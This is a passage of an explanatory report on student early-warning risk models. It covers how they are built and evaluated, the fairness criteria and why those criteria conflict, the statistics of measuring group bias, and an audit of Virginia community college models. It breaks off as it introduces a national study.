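# Early-warning models in education and how their accuracy differs across student groups and over time

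## How early-warning models are built from student records

An early-warning model in education is a rule or statistical model that uses student records to estimate who is at risk of a bad outcome, such as failing a course, dropping out or not graduating. Schools and colleges run these models on their current students. When a student's estimated risk passes a set threshold, the system flags the student, and a teacher, counsellor or adviser decides what to do. Schools use the models to decide who gets help first, because counsellors cannot meet with every new ninth grader in September, and waiting until a student is obviously failing may be too late.

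### The 2007 studies and the spread of flags

Early-warning systems grew out of what Americans in the early 2000s called the dropout crisis. The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, led schools, districts and states to collect much more data on their students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) dates the boom in early-warning systems to two 2007 studies, one on Chicago and one on Philadelphia.

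Elaine Allensworth and John Easton, of a University of Chicago research group that studies the city's public schools, found that grades, course failures and absences in the first year of high school could identify students at risk of dropping out. At the time, almost half of students in the Chicago district did not graduate. Allensworth called dropping out "a predictable event" in the study's announcement (UChicago Consortium, 2018), and the head of the school system mailed a summary to the homes of about 30,000 incoming freshmen. The district then built a large effort around one indicator, whether a freshman is "on track", which means having enough credits to move up to tenth grade and no more than one semester F in a core course. On-track students are almost four times more likely to graduate than the rest, according to the UChicago Consortium. The before-and-after comparisons later in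 this report address whether the effort itself raised graduation. A companion report, hosted by the American Institutes for Research (2021), extends the finding to students with disabilities and to students who entered high school two or more years below grade level.

In *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path* (2007), Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver followed all 12,972 students who were in sixth grade in Philadelphia's public schools in 1996–97 for eight years. They looked for warning signs in the students' records by the end of sixth grade that predicted who would not graduate. A warning sign had to meet two criteria. About 75% or more of the students who had it must have failed to graduate, and it must have identified about 10% or more of all nongraduates. Attendance of 80% or less, failing mathematics, failing English and an out-of-school suspension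 each met both criteria. An unsatisfactory behaviour mark on the final report card fell just short of the first, because 71% of the students who had one failed to graduate, but it identified half of all nongraduates. The researchers kept it and dropped suspension, since nearly every suspended student also had an unsatisfactory behaviour mark.

The four remaining flags together identified 60% of the students who would not graduate. Fifth-grade test scores were poor predictors, and the flags explained 34 times more of the variation in graduation than race did. Warning signs identify more students in later grades. ASCD's *An Early Warning System* reports that 80% of Philadelphia dropouts had shown a warning sign by the first year of high school.

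This work produced the "ABC" indicators: attendance, behaviour and coursework. Schools already recorded all three, so using them required little extra data collection. Education Week (2011) reported that a growing number of states had data systems that flagged students who were not on track to graduate, and that others were building them. Most states began to report graduation rates consistently in 2010–11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Every Student Succeeds Act*, which gave them a common measure of the outcome.

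By the 2014–15 school year, about half of US high schools had some version of an early-warning system. The U.S. Department of Education's *Early Warning Systems* uses a nationally representative sample of 2,142 public high schools from that year, and Perdomo and colleagues give the result as 52%. The latest figure is from June 2025, when 62% of US public schools reported in a federal survey that they used a universal screening tool to identify at-risk students from student-level data, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one also includes elementary and middle schools, and "screening tool" may cover more than the earlier survey counted. Colleges also use predictive models to guide admissions and decide which students get more intensive advising, as Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues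 (2021) describe in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*. No national survey seems to count the colleges' models in the same way.

### Choosing the outcome and assembling the records

Ines, an invented example, is a sixth grader in a city district. This year she missed about 25 of 180 school days (14%). She failed mathematics, passed English, and received satisfactory behaviour marks from all her teachers. In June, her district wants to estimate her risk of not graduating.

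The district first has to decide what counts as graduating. Balfanz and colleagues counted only students who graduated from the Philadelphia school district, on time or one year late, so students who transferred elsewhere were counted as nongraduates. They chose this definition because adolescents who transfer after trouble at school drop out in high numbers, and leaving transfers out of the count inflates the graduation rate. Still, of the 2,765 students who had no flags and did not graduate, 21% had transferred or moved. If an earlier student much like Ines moved out of the city and graduated elsewhere, the district's data list that student as a nongraduate. A model that learns from such data will rate children from families that move often as riskier than they are.

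Graduation is also, like first-year grades, what Anahideh and colleagues call a proxy for success, which nobody can observe directly. Neither measures how much help a student needs. A student who graduates with barely passing grades after four years without support counts as a success, so a model that predicts graduation will tend to miss similar students.

College models often predict a nearer-term outcome, such as the result of a single course. Howard, Meehan and Parnell (2017), in *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level*, modelled a first-year statistics course in Dublin. They predicted each student's final percentage mark because reducing marks to pass or fail discards information. They excluded students who did not sit the final examination or whose personal circumstances affected their official grade, leaving 136 of the 144 registered students.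 The eight excluded students may well include those it is most important to identify early.

Developers then assemble the records. The Philadelphia researchers had attendance, course marks, behaviour marks, suspensions, test scores and demographic data from the district's files. Wisconsin's statewide model uses more than 40 items per student, some of which describe the school rather than the student. The Dublin researchers used students' background (gender, programme, whether they were repeating the course), their marks on weekly assessments, and their clicks on the course website, counted weekly for each of 15 folders of material.

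Some of these items are measurements and others are judgements. Philadelphia teachers rated each student's behaviour as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent, and 38% of sixth graders received at least one unsatisfactory mark. This was by far the most common flag. Of the 3,498 students with exactly one flag, 2,577 had it for behaviour. If teachers judge the same conduct more harshly in one group than in another, that difference enters the model through the marks. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem, because students with unsatisfactory marks do graduate at lower rates. Suspensions have the same weakness, since an adult decides on each one.

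Other items are missing from the records. Anahideh and colleagues used a national survey that began with tenth graders in 2002. Data on relationships with teachers were missing for a third of the students, weekly hours of paid work for 12%, and first-year college grades for 7%. A model builder can drop incomplete records, which removes those students from the training data, or fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. In Anahideh and colleagues' tests, imputation added bias whenever the students being scored resembled those in the training data. Students who have just arrived from another district or country tend to have the least complete records, so their predictions depend most on how the builder handles the gaps.

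Every item of student data used in a prediction must date from before the prediction is made. Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, warns that many published models accidentally break this rule, for example by including grades that students earned after the supposed prediction date. This error, called data leakage, makes a model look better in testing than it can be in use.

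An early cut-off leaves time to help students but gives the model little data. In the Dublin course, Howard and colleagues judged weeks 5 and 6 of a 12-week semester the best time to predict, because the prediction was reasonably accurate and students could still change how they studied. They also warn that if a week 5 test takes two weeks to mark, its results belong in the week 7 prediction.

### From records to a risk estimate

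To train a model, the builder uses a computer to find how past students' records relate to their known outcomes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program repeatedly predicts each past student's outcome, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weight it gives each item to reduce the error. Ines's district would need records from students who were in sixth grade at least six or seven years ago, and that delay causes problems in later cohorts. A district without enough history can start from a model trained on a larger district's data, but Gillani and colleagues caution that this may carry over the larger district's biases.

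The simplest kind of model can be worked out by hand. Under the Philadelphia rule, a teacher counts how many of the four flags a student has. Of the sixth graders with no flags, 56% graduated within a year of the expected date. The figure was 36% for those with one flag, 21% for two, 13% for three and 7% for four. Ines has one flag, for mathematics, so her estimated risk of not graduating by then is 64%. Anyone can check that figure and explain it to her parents. But the rule is crude. Her 25 missed days don't affect the estimate because her attendance stayed above 80%, and a classmate with good grades and 79% attendance also gets one flag, and so the same estimate.

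Logistic regression, which Howard and colleagues cite as the most popular prediction method in education, replaces the count with a weighted sum. Suppose Ines's district has fitted one, with these invented weights:

score = −2.0 + 0.08 × (% of days absent) + 1.0 (if failed mathematics) + 0.7 (if failed English) + 0.9 (if any unsatisfactory behaviour mark)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Ines scores −2.0 + 1.12 + 1.0 = 0.12, which gives a risk of 53%. If the threshold is 50%, the system flags her. Each absence now raises the risk slightly, and each item has a visible weight, so a counsellor can see that the failed mathematics course put her above the threshold. If she had passed it, her risk would have been 29%.

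By the same arithmetic, missing data or a single teacher's mark can change whether a student is flagged. Suppose Ines had changed districts during the year and her attendance file had not followed her. If the software filled the gap with the district's average absence rate, say 6%, her risk would drop to 37% and she would not be flagged. A classmate with the same absences as Ines who passed both subjects has a risk of 29%. One unsatisfactory behaviour mark from one teacher would raise that to just over 50%, and the classmate would be flagged. Whether the flag helps or harms the classmate depends on how the school uses it.

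A decision tree instead sorts students by a chain of questions (did the student miss more than 10% of days? if so, did the student fail mathematics?) and predicts for each student the average outcome of past students with the same answers. A single tree is unstable, so builders combine many into an ensemble. A random forest averages trees trained on different random samples, while boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Ensembles can capture combinations that a plain weighted sum cannot, such as absences mattering much more once a student has failed a course. In Dublin, Howard and colleagues compared eight methods and chose an ensemble called BART, which by week 6 predicted final marks to within about 6.5 percentage points on average. BART also gives a range around each prediction, which shows staff how uncertain the prediction is.

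How much a complex model improves on a simple one depends on the records. Four yes-or-no flags can combine in only sixteen ways, so a table of sixteen graduation rates would work as well as an ensemble. A complex model can help more when the records are detailed, such as weekly counts of clicks in fifteen folders. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, an account of how Wisconsin built its model, argues that many simple indicators strike a poor balance between finding likely dropouts and raising false alarms. But a school will have a hard time acting on a score it cannot explain, and no method can fix an outcome or a behaviour mark that was wrong to begin with.

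### Testing the model and setting the threshold

A model can fit its training data by memorising quirks, so builders test it on students who were not in that data. Howard and colleagues split their class into ten parts, trained the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. This guards against memorising, but all the students still came from one class in one year. Balfanz and colleagues chose their flags and tested them on the same sixth graders. With only four flags and about 12,000 students, this probably inflated the results very little, but the test does not show how well the flags would work in another city or decade.

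A model can flag a student who would have succeeded, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag one who does not succeed, which is a missed student. The threshold for flagging students sets the trade-off between these errors, and we can calculate that trade-off from the Philadelphia counts, which cover 12,037 students.

| Rule for flagging | Students flagged | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
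|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more warning signs | 5,772 | 40% | 32% | 29% |
| Two or more | 2,274 | 73% | 8% | 17% |
| Three or more | 945 | 88% | 2% | 12% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The first rule flagged 1,662 students who went on to graduate. These false alarms make up 32% of the 5,162 students who graduated, which is the false alarm rate, and 29% of the 5,772 students with a flag. A student who is going to graduate therefore has a 32% chance of being flagged by mistake, while 29% of the names on a counsellor's list are mistakes.

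The best choice among the three rules depends on what the school does with a flag and how many staff it has to respond. If a flag leads to a friendly phone call, a false alarm does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. If it leads to a place in a remedial class, or if there are only two counsellors, a higher threshold makes more sense. No threshold on these records can find every student who will not graduate. Balfanz and colleagues identified the strongest 7% of sixth graders, who had proficient test scores, attendance of 90% or more, passes in both subjects and no bad behaviour marks. Even in this group, 29% did not graduate from the district.

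The flags could not have affected these counts, because the children were in sixth grade a decade before the flags existed. In a working system, schools help the students they flag. A flagged student who then graduates may have been a false alarm or may have graduated because of the help, and the records do not show which.

A fixed threshold also flags more students in some districts and years than in others. Many schools watch for students who miss 10% or more of school days. In *Chronic Absenteeism Still a Struggle in 2024–2025*, Diliberti, Chu and colleagues (2025) estimate from a survey of district leaders that about 22% of US students missed that much school in 2024–25, up from about 15% before the pandemic. The share was 30% or more in 44% of urban districts, compared with 7% of suburban ones. In an urban district where the threshold flags three in ten students, it does little to help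 counsellors decide where to begin.

Because the error rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not. It is the chance that a model ranks a random student who fails as riskier than a random student who succeeds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking Philadelphia students by their number of warning signs gives an AUC of about 0.66, if ties count as half. Paz cites college models that combine grades, attendance and clicks and have AUCs above 0.80, but those models predict different outcomes for different students, and leakage may have inflated some of the published figures.

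The AUC measures only how well a model ranks students by risk. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If the model in Ines's district is well calibrated, about 53 of every hundred students with an estimated risk of 53% will not graduate. Halving every student's estimated risk would leave the AUC unchanged, since the order would stay the same, but the estimates would be far too low and a threshold of 50% would flag nobody. A school therefore needs good calibration if it flags everybody above a fixed percentage, but not if it only wants to call the twenty riskiest students first.

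Staff usually see much less than the model produces. The best-known college system, Course Signals at Purdue University, shows its prediction as a traffic light on the student's course page. The lecturer can then email or text the student, refer them to an adviser, or arrange a meeting, as Howard and colleagues describe. Colours are quick to read, but they hide differences in predicted risk. With a single cutoff at 50%, students at 53% and 95% would both show red, while students at 5% and 49% would look equally safe.

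## Why a model makes different errors for different groups

A district that uses one model and one threshold for every student will usually raise more false alarms in some groups than in others. Flawed data can cause this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the recorded outcome may be less accurate for one group, as it would be in Philadelphia if one group's children transferred out of the district more often. An item such as attendance may also predict graduation better in one group than in another, and a model can learn little about a group with few students in the training data. But even perfect records would not make the errors equal, because groups differ in the share of their students who graduate.

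### One threshold and two groups

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 students each, and 900 students in A and 700 in B will graduate. A model estimates each student's risk of not graduating as either 5% or 55%, and the system flags every student whose risk is above 20%. The estimates are correct in both groups, so 95% of unflagged students and 45% of flagged students graduate. These rates produce 900 graduates in A and 700 in B only if the system flags 100 students in A and 500 in B.

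| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, did not graduate | 55 | 275 |
| Flagged, graduated (false alarms) | 45 | 225 |
| Not flagged, did not graduate (missed students) | 45 | 25 |
| Not flagged, graduated | 855 | 475 |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a future graduate in B is more than six times as likely to be flagged as one in A. Whether this counts as bias depends on the criterion. In the formulas below, Y = 1 for a student who does not graduate and 0 for one who does, F = 1 for a flagged student, S is the estimated risk and G is the group. A model meets a criterion if the quantity in its formula is the same for every group.

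| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | P(F = 1 ∣ G): the share of all students who have a flag | 10% | 50% |
| Equal false alarm rates | P(F = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G): the share of graduates who have a flag | 5% | 32% |
| Equal miss rates | P(F = 0 ∣ Y = 1, G): the share of non-graduates without a flag | 45% | 8% |
| Equalized odds | Both the false alarm rate and the miss rate | 5%, 45% | 32%, 8% |
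| Predictive parity | P(Y = 0 ∣ F = 1, G): the share of flags that are wrong | 45% | 45% |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) = s: at each score, the actual rate matches the estimate | met | met |
| Equal AUC | P(S₁ > S₀ ∣ G): the chance that a random non-graduate has a higher score than a random graduate, with ties counted as half | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The model meets predictive parity and calibration but fails every other fairness criterion. It produces far more false alarms in group B and misses far more students in group A, and its AUC is slightly higher in group B.

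Equal flag rates are easy to check, more so than any other criterion, but they are probably the hardest to defend here. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that requiring equal rates rules out even a perfect model, which in this example would flag 100 students in A and 300 in B. A model could also meet the requirement by flagging the right students in one group and random students in the other. They proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect model always meets.

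The names of the errors are confusing because researchers differ on which result they count as positive. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, count graduating as positive, so a graduate who was predicted not to graduate is a "false negative". Researchers who count dropping out as positive call the same student a "false positive". Anyone comparing two studies has to check first which result is positive in each.

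### Why the criteria conflict

The theory came out of a dispute about criminal courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct.

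Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, with a formula that links the two claims. In the terms used here, p is the share of a group that does not graduate and w is the share of its flags that are wrong:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × (1 − miss rate)

For group A, this gives a false alarm rate of 0.10/0.90 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.55, or 5%. For group B, the rate is 0.30/0.70 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.92, or 32%. If w is the same in both groups and p is not, the false alarm rates and miss rates cannot both be equal, unless the flags are never wrong or never catch anyone. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce some imbalance in error rates.

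Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, future graduates have the same average score in both groups, and future non-graduates do too. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

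Suppose the average score is x for non-graduates and y for graduates in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its share of non-graduates, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. In the example, graduates have an average score of 7.5% in group A and 21% in group B.

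This conflict arises however the scores are produced, so a counsellor who estimates risks by judgement faces it too. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can even come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) found a way around these results in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. The proofs apply every condition to the same output, either the score or the flag. Reich and Vijaykumar instead asked for calibrated scores and equal error rates in the flags. They showed that a model can sometimes achieve both with a common threshold if the records are informative enough, as it did on the COMPAS data.

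In the example, the district can also equalize the error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, but it would make more errors overall. One way is to flag about 162 randomly chosen low-risk students in A and remove the flags from about 156 randomly chosen high-risk students in B. Both groups then have a false alarm rate of 22% and a miss rate of 37%. The district can recalculate the scores so that they stay calibrated and on the correct side of the 20% threshold. But 76% of the flags in A are now wrong, compared with 45% in B. In total, missed students rise from 70 to about 148 and false alarms from 270 to about 354. More informative records would reduce the number of added errors.

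### How the same model can look biased in opposite directions

Now suppose the model gives everyone in B the same scores and flags as before, but only 35% of B's flagged students graduate. Their scores put their risk at 55% when it is really 65%, so the model understates risk in B. This can happen when the records leave out something that makes graduation harder for that group. Even so, 175 of the 650 graduates in B are flagged, a false alarm rate of 27%, which is still more than five times the rate in A.

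Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without making a mistake. One who compares false alarm rates will report that the model overstates group B's risk, while one who compares students with the same score will report that it understates that risk. Most of the college studies that Gándara and colleagues review found more false alarms among racially minoritized students, whereas researchers in Virginia's community colleges found that a model understated Black students' risk. Wisconsin's dropout model has also received two conflicting assessments. Each case is discussed in a later section.

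The two diagnoses also call for opposite corrections. Raising B's scores would correct the understated risk, but it can push more of the group's students over the threshold and add false alarms. Reducing false alarms means flagging fewer students in B, even though the flagged students are already at higher risk than their scores indicate.

A gap in false alarm rates alone is therefore weak evidence of unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group's rate may be higher because the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or only because more of its members are at risk. A higher rate also does not necessarily mean that the model has worse information about the group. In the Florida data, their own risk model had an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, despite a much higher false alarm rate for black defendants. They then deliberately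 made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk black defendants and giving them all the same average score. When the false alarm rates became equal, the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

Calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores loan applicants only by postal code. If black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Similarly, a district that scored every student by their school's past graduation rate could produce calibrated scores, but it would flag students who are doing well at schools with low graduation rates.

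No criterion in the table can detect an error in the recorded outcome. Equal flag rates don't depend on the outcome, and the other criteria compare predictions with the recorded outcome, whether or not it is correct. If a district wrongly counts many of group B's transfers as dropouts, a model can be perfectly calibrated to those records and still overestimate how many of group B's students drop out.

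### Help, stigma and the choice of measure

Chouldechova analysed penalties, such as a longer sentence for people rated as high risk, but she notes that some risk tools direct support to people instead. School flags can do both. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two composite students based on fieldwork at an Ontario college. The system flags one, a 19-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college, largely because of her postal code, funding source and family background. She is managing well, and she experiences the flag as a judgement that she does not belong. The other is an international student struggling in his third language. Past international students completed at high rates, so he gets a low risk score and no adviser contacts him.

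If a flag brings tutoring or a helpful phone call, errors harm the students the model misses, so the miss rate is the figure to compare. Group A fares worse by this measure, because 45 of its 100 non-graduates get no help, compared with 25 of 300 in B. Calibration also matters, because when a model understates risk in B, students in A can get help ahead of students in B who need it more.

If a flag brings stigma, lower expectations or a place in a remedial class, the false alarm rate matters more, and B is clearly worse off. A counsellor deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know the share of flags that are wrong. A district dividing up a tutoring budget needs the flag rate, which shows where the money will go. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks students, so it cannot show whether a score of 40% corresponds to the same actual risk in A as in B.

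Gándara and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical from practical unfairness. A model that predicts worse outcomes for racially minoritized students fails the test of equal flag rates, but a college may be justified in using it to direct more financial aid to those students.

Researchers disagree about whether fairness ever requires equal false alarm rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of weak predictions from the disadvantaged group to the institution, which then has a reason to collect better data. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, rejects equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness, mainly because equalizing them forces an institution to set different thresholds for different groups regardless of the groups' interests. It treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, because people can still complain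 that a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary.

The objection is convincing when a false alarm harms everyone about equally. It is weaker if a flag confirms a stereotype that teachers already hold about one group, because a false alarm then does more harm to students in that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such unequal harm could justify separate thresholds. The argument would then depend on evidence about harm, which error rates do not measure.

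### Measuring a gap with too few students

Even after choosing a measure, a researcher has to decide whether a gap is real. Education researchers often use ABROCA, the "absolute between-ROC area", which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019. A group's ROC curve plots the share of failing students whom the model catches against the false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under that curve, and ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups:

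ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here t is the false alarm rate. Taking the absolute difference matters when the curves cross. In the two-group example, the model does better for group A at low false alarm rates and better for group B at high ones. The two groups' AUCs differ by only 0.05 because these gaps largely cancel, while ABROCA is 0.14.

ABROCA covers all thresholds, so it may not reflect what happens at the one a school uses. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared six models that predict whether US law students will pass the bar exam. One had the lowest ABROCA, about 0.03, yet its false alarm rates for white and non-white students differed by 47 percentage points. Another had no gap in flag rates or error rates, apparently because it predicted that everyone would pass.

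A bigger difficulty is that ABROCA can never be negative, so chance differences between two curves add to the area instead of averaging out. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups, with an AUC of 0.8 in each and a true ABROCA of zero. With 100 students in the test data, the median measured value was 0.08, and the range containing 95% of the values started at 0.03. The median fell to 0.04 with 500 students and 0.03 with 1,000. The values were skewed toward high results, and more so when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as often happens in dropout data.

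*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of group differences besides ABROCA also come out too high on average. It warns that model builders may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove gaps that are partly noise.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a test that shuffles the group labels at random many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger value than the real data. The test guards against false findings of bias but needs many students. In simulations with 1,000 students in the test set, it had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with the same probability often required well over 2,000 students. Test sets in higher education rarely exceed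 2,000, which Borchers suggests may explain why some studies find bias and others, in similar conditions, do not.

Ordinary error rates are also unreliable for small groups. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated predictions with the same 10% error rate for everyone. When the group of interest had 10 students out of 1,000, the gap between one of its error rates and everyone else's ranged from −12 to +19 percentage points in the middle 90% of runs, so a researcher could have reported strong bias in either direction. With 500 students out of 10,000, the range was −2 to +3 points. Some published studies set their minimum group size at 10 students. One study that Choi and colleagues cite compared AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 with only 18 Hispanic or Latino students in the data.

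They also built a simple dropout model from the records of 3,630 college students. It missed 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men who did. One would expect a higher miss rate for women from the base rates, since 70% of the women graduated, compared with 44% of the men. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −3 to +15 percentage points. The data are compatible with either no difference or a large one, so a result like this cannot show that a model is unbiased.

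Large data sets allow firmer answers. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. This task differs from early warning but raises the same statistical problem. On a mathematics platform with almost 119,000 students, ABROCA between poorer students and the rest was only about 0.02, but shuffling the labels never produced a value that high for any of the models. In data from the Open University, gaps of 0.015 to 0.019 between men and women mostly remained significant after correction for having run 44 tests, while age gaps of nearly the same size did not. The audit also found no significant gap for disabled students in the Open University data, but only 327 of the 3,965 test students had a recorded disability, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap. For groups this small,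 Borchers recommends pooling data from several institutions.

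## Tests on past student records

To look for unequal errors, researchers usually train a model on some past student records, test it on others, and compare its mistakes across student groups. They can do this without changing anything at a college, and they can use enough records to avoid the small samples that weaken many audits.

### Virginia's community colleges

In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) tested two models on records from Virginia's 23 community colleges. Bird and colleagues described the work in more detail in a 2023 working paper with the same title.

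The course model predicts whether a student will finish a course with a C or better. A D counts as failure because some Virginia programmes do not accept it and other colleges rarely give transfer credit for it. The data cover 5.2 million student-course records. The researchers trained the model on the records from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on the 754,000 from 2019. The model uses 287 predictors, including the student's age, past grades and credits, the average past grade in the course, and whether the instructor works full-time.

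The degree model predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years. The researchers trained it on 323,000 students who first enrolled between 2007 and early 2012, and tested it on 63,000 who enrolled over the following year. A college has to score many students who have been there for only a term or two, so the researchers cut off each past student's history at a random point, making the mix of long and short histories match that of students enrolled in 2019.

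Both models are logistic regressions, and neither uses race. Random forests had AUCs about 1% higher and left similar gaps between Black and White students.

| | Course model: White | Course model: Black | Degree model: White | Degree model: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who succeeded | 80% | 69% | 39% | 22% |
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
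| Miss rate | 48% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 44% | 13% | 10% |
| Success among the 30% with the lowest scores | 53.8% | 47.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

The false alarm rates follow from the other rows by Chouldechova's formula. In the three rows of error rates, a student counts as flagged if the predicted chance of success is below the training-data average, which was 75% for courses and 34% for degrees. In the degree model, this threshold flags more than half of the White students and more than three-quarters of the Black students. Few colleges could afford to help that many students.

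The AUC was slightly lower for Black students in both models. Bird and colleagues put more weight on calibration. Suppose a college offers tutoring to the 30% of students with the lowest scores in the course model. About 54% of the White students on that list would have completed the course, compared with 47% of the Black students. Black students also did worse than White students within almost every narrow band of scores, so some White students would get tutoring ahead of Black students who were more likely to fail.

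To estimate how many students this affects, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They started with everyone below the threshold. If the Black students on the list had a lower success rate than the White students, they added the Black student with the next-lowest score and removed the White student with the highest score. They repeated the swap until the two success rates were equal. When the list was the tenth of students that the course model rated riskiest, the corrected version had 23% more Black students and 14% fewer White students. It included 17.3% of all Black students, up from 14.1%. A college could not correct a live list this way, because the method requires knowing who will succeed.

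The size of the gap depends on the threshold. In the working paper, the degree model's gap was nearly four times larger for the riskiest tenth of students than for the riskiest half, where the corrected list had only 4.4% more Black students. In the published version, Bird and colleagues report that it was more than five times larger. The course model's gap was about the same at every threshold in the working paper, but in the published version it was larger for the riskiest half than for the riskiest tenth. The sizes of the gaps therefore seem sensitive to details of the analysis, although their direction did not change.

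The simulation may also overstate the problem, because it compares averages over everyone on the list. A perfectly calibrated model could give every listed student a risk of either 60% or 90%. If two-thirds of the listed Black students and one-third of the listed White students are at 90%, the average risks are 80% and 70%. The simulation would start swapping students, even though students with the same score have the same risk. A similar effect probably occurs in the degree model, where well over a tenth of Black students fall in the riskiest tenth. The comparison within narrow score bands avoids this problem, so the evidence of poor calibration is stronger for the course model.

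The practical consequences differ too. In the degree model, about 96% of the students in the lowest 30% did not finish, whatever their race. Replacing some students on a list of that 30% with others would change who gets help, but almost everyone on either list would need it.

#### Adding race to the models

The researchers then added each student's race to the models, with opposite effects. In the course model, it reduced the calibration gap, especially among the highest-risk students. With everything else held equal, being Black lowered the predicted log-odds of completing the course by 0.3, enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 43%. The other predictors had evidently left out something that made courses harder for Black students to complete.

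In the degree model, the same adjustment was only 0.03 and could have been due to chance, and adding race made the gap slightly larger. Training a separate model for each group made the gap much larger at most thresholds. The separate model for Black students places exactly a tenth of them in its riskiest tenth, whereas the shared model placed many more of them in its riskiest tenth.

The AUCs barely moved in any of these versions, so an audit that looked only at the AUC would have missed both effects.

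#### Why the records predict less well for Black students

Bird and colleagues tested several explanations for the gaps, including that Black and White students choose different courses and programmes, so "success" means different things for them. Models trained on a single popular course had gaps as large as the full model's, or slightly larger. Models for single degree programmes did not consistently have smaller gaps, though one science programme had almost no gap.

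Another possible reason for the gap was that most students in the training data were White. To test this, the researchers removed non-Black students until there were equal numbers of Black and non-Black students. The course model's gap stayed about the same, and the degree model's gap grew for the highest-risk students.

Short enrolment histories explained more of the calibration gap. Black students leave college earlier on average, so those in the test data were more likely than White students to be in their first term, by 17% in the course data and 25% in the degree data. The course model has no college grades or completed credits for a new student, so it relies on age, current enrolment, and facts about the course and instructor. The calibration gap among first-time students was more than double the gap among returning students. Among the five most popular courses, the gap was by far the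 smallest in a second English course, which students can rarely take in their first term.

This accounts for only part of the difference. Bird and colleagues conclude that the records colleges keep are less informative about Black students' success. They trained separate models of degree completion for each group. On a standard measure of fit, where 0 means no explanatory power and 1 means a perfect fit, the model for White students scored 0.60 and the model for Black students scored 0.42. The evidence is weaker for course models, where one of three fit measures was slightly higher for Black students. Measures of this kind also depend partly on how common the outcome is. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, adding high school transcripts, surveys of new students, or activity on course websites might shrink the gap, which a college could test.

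### A national study of 2002 tenth graders

Gándara and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used the same federal survey of 2002 tenth graders as Anahideh and colleagues, with data on 15,244 students. Among those who attended a four-year college, they predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation.

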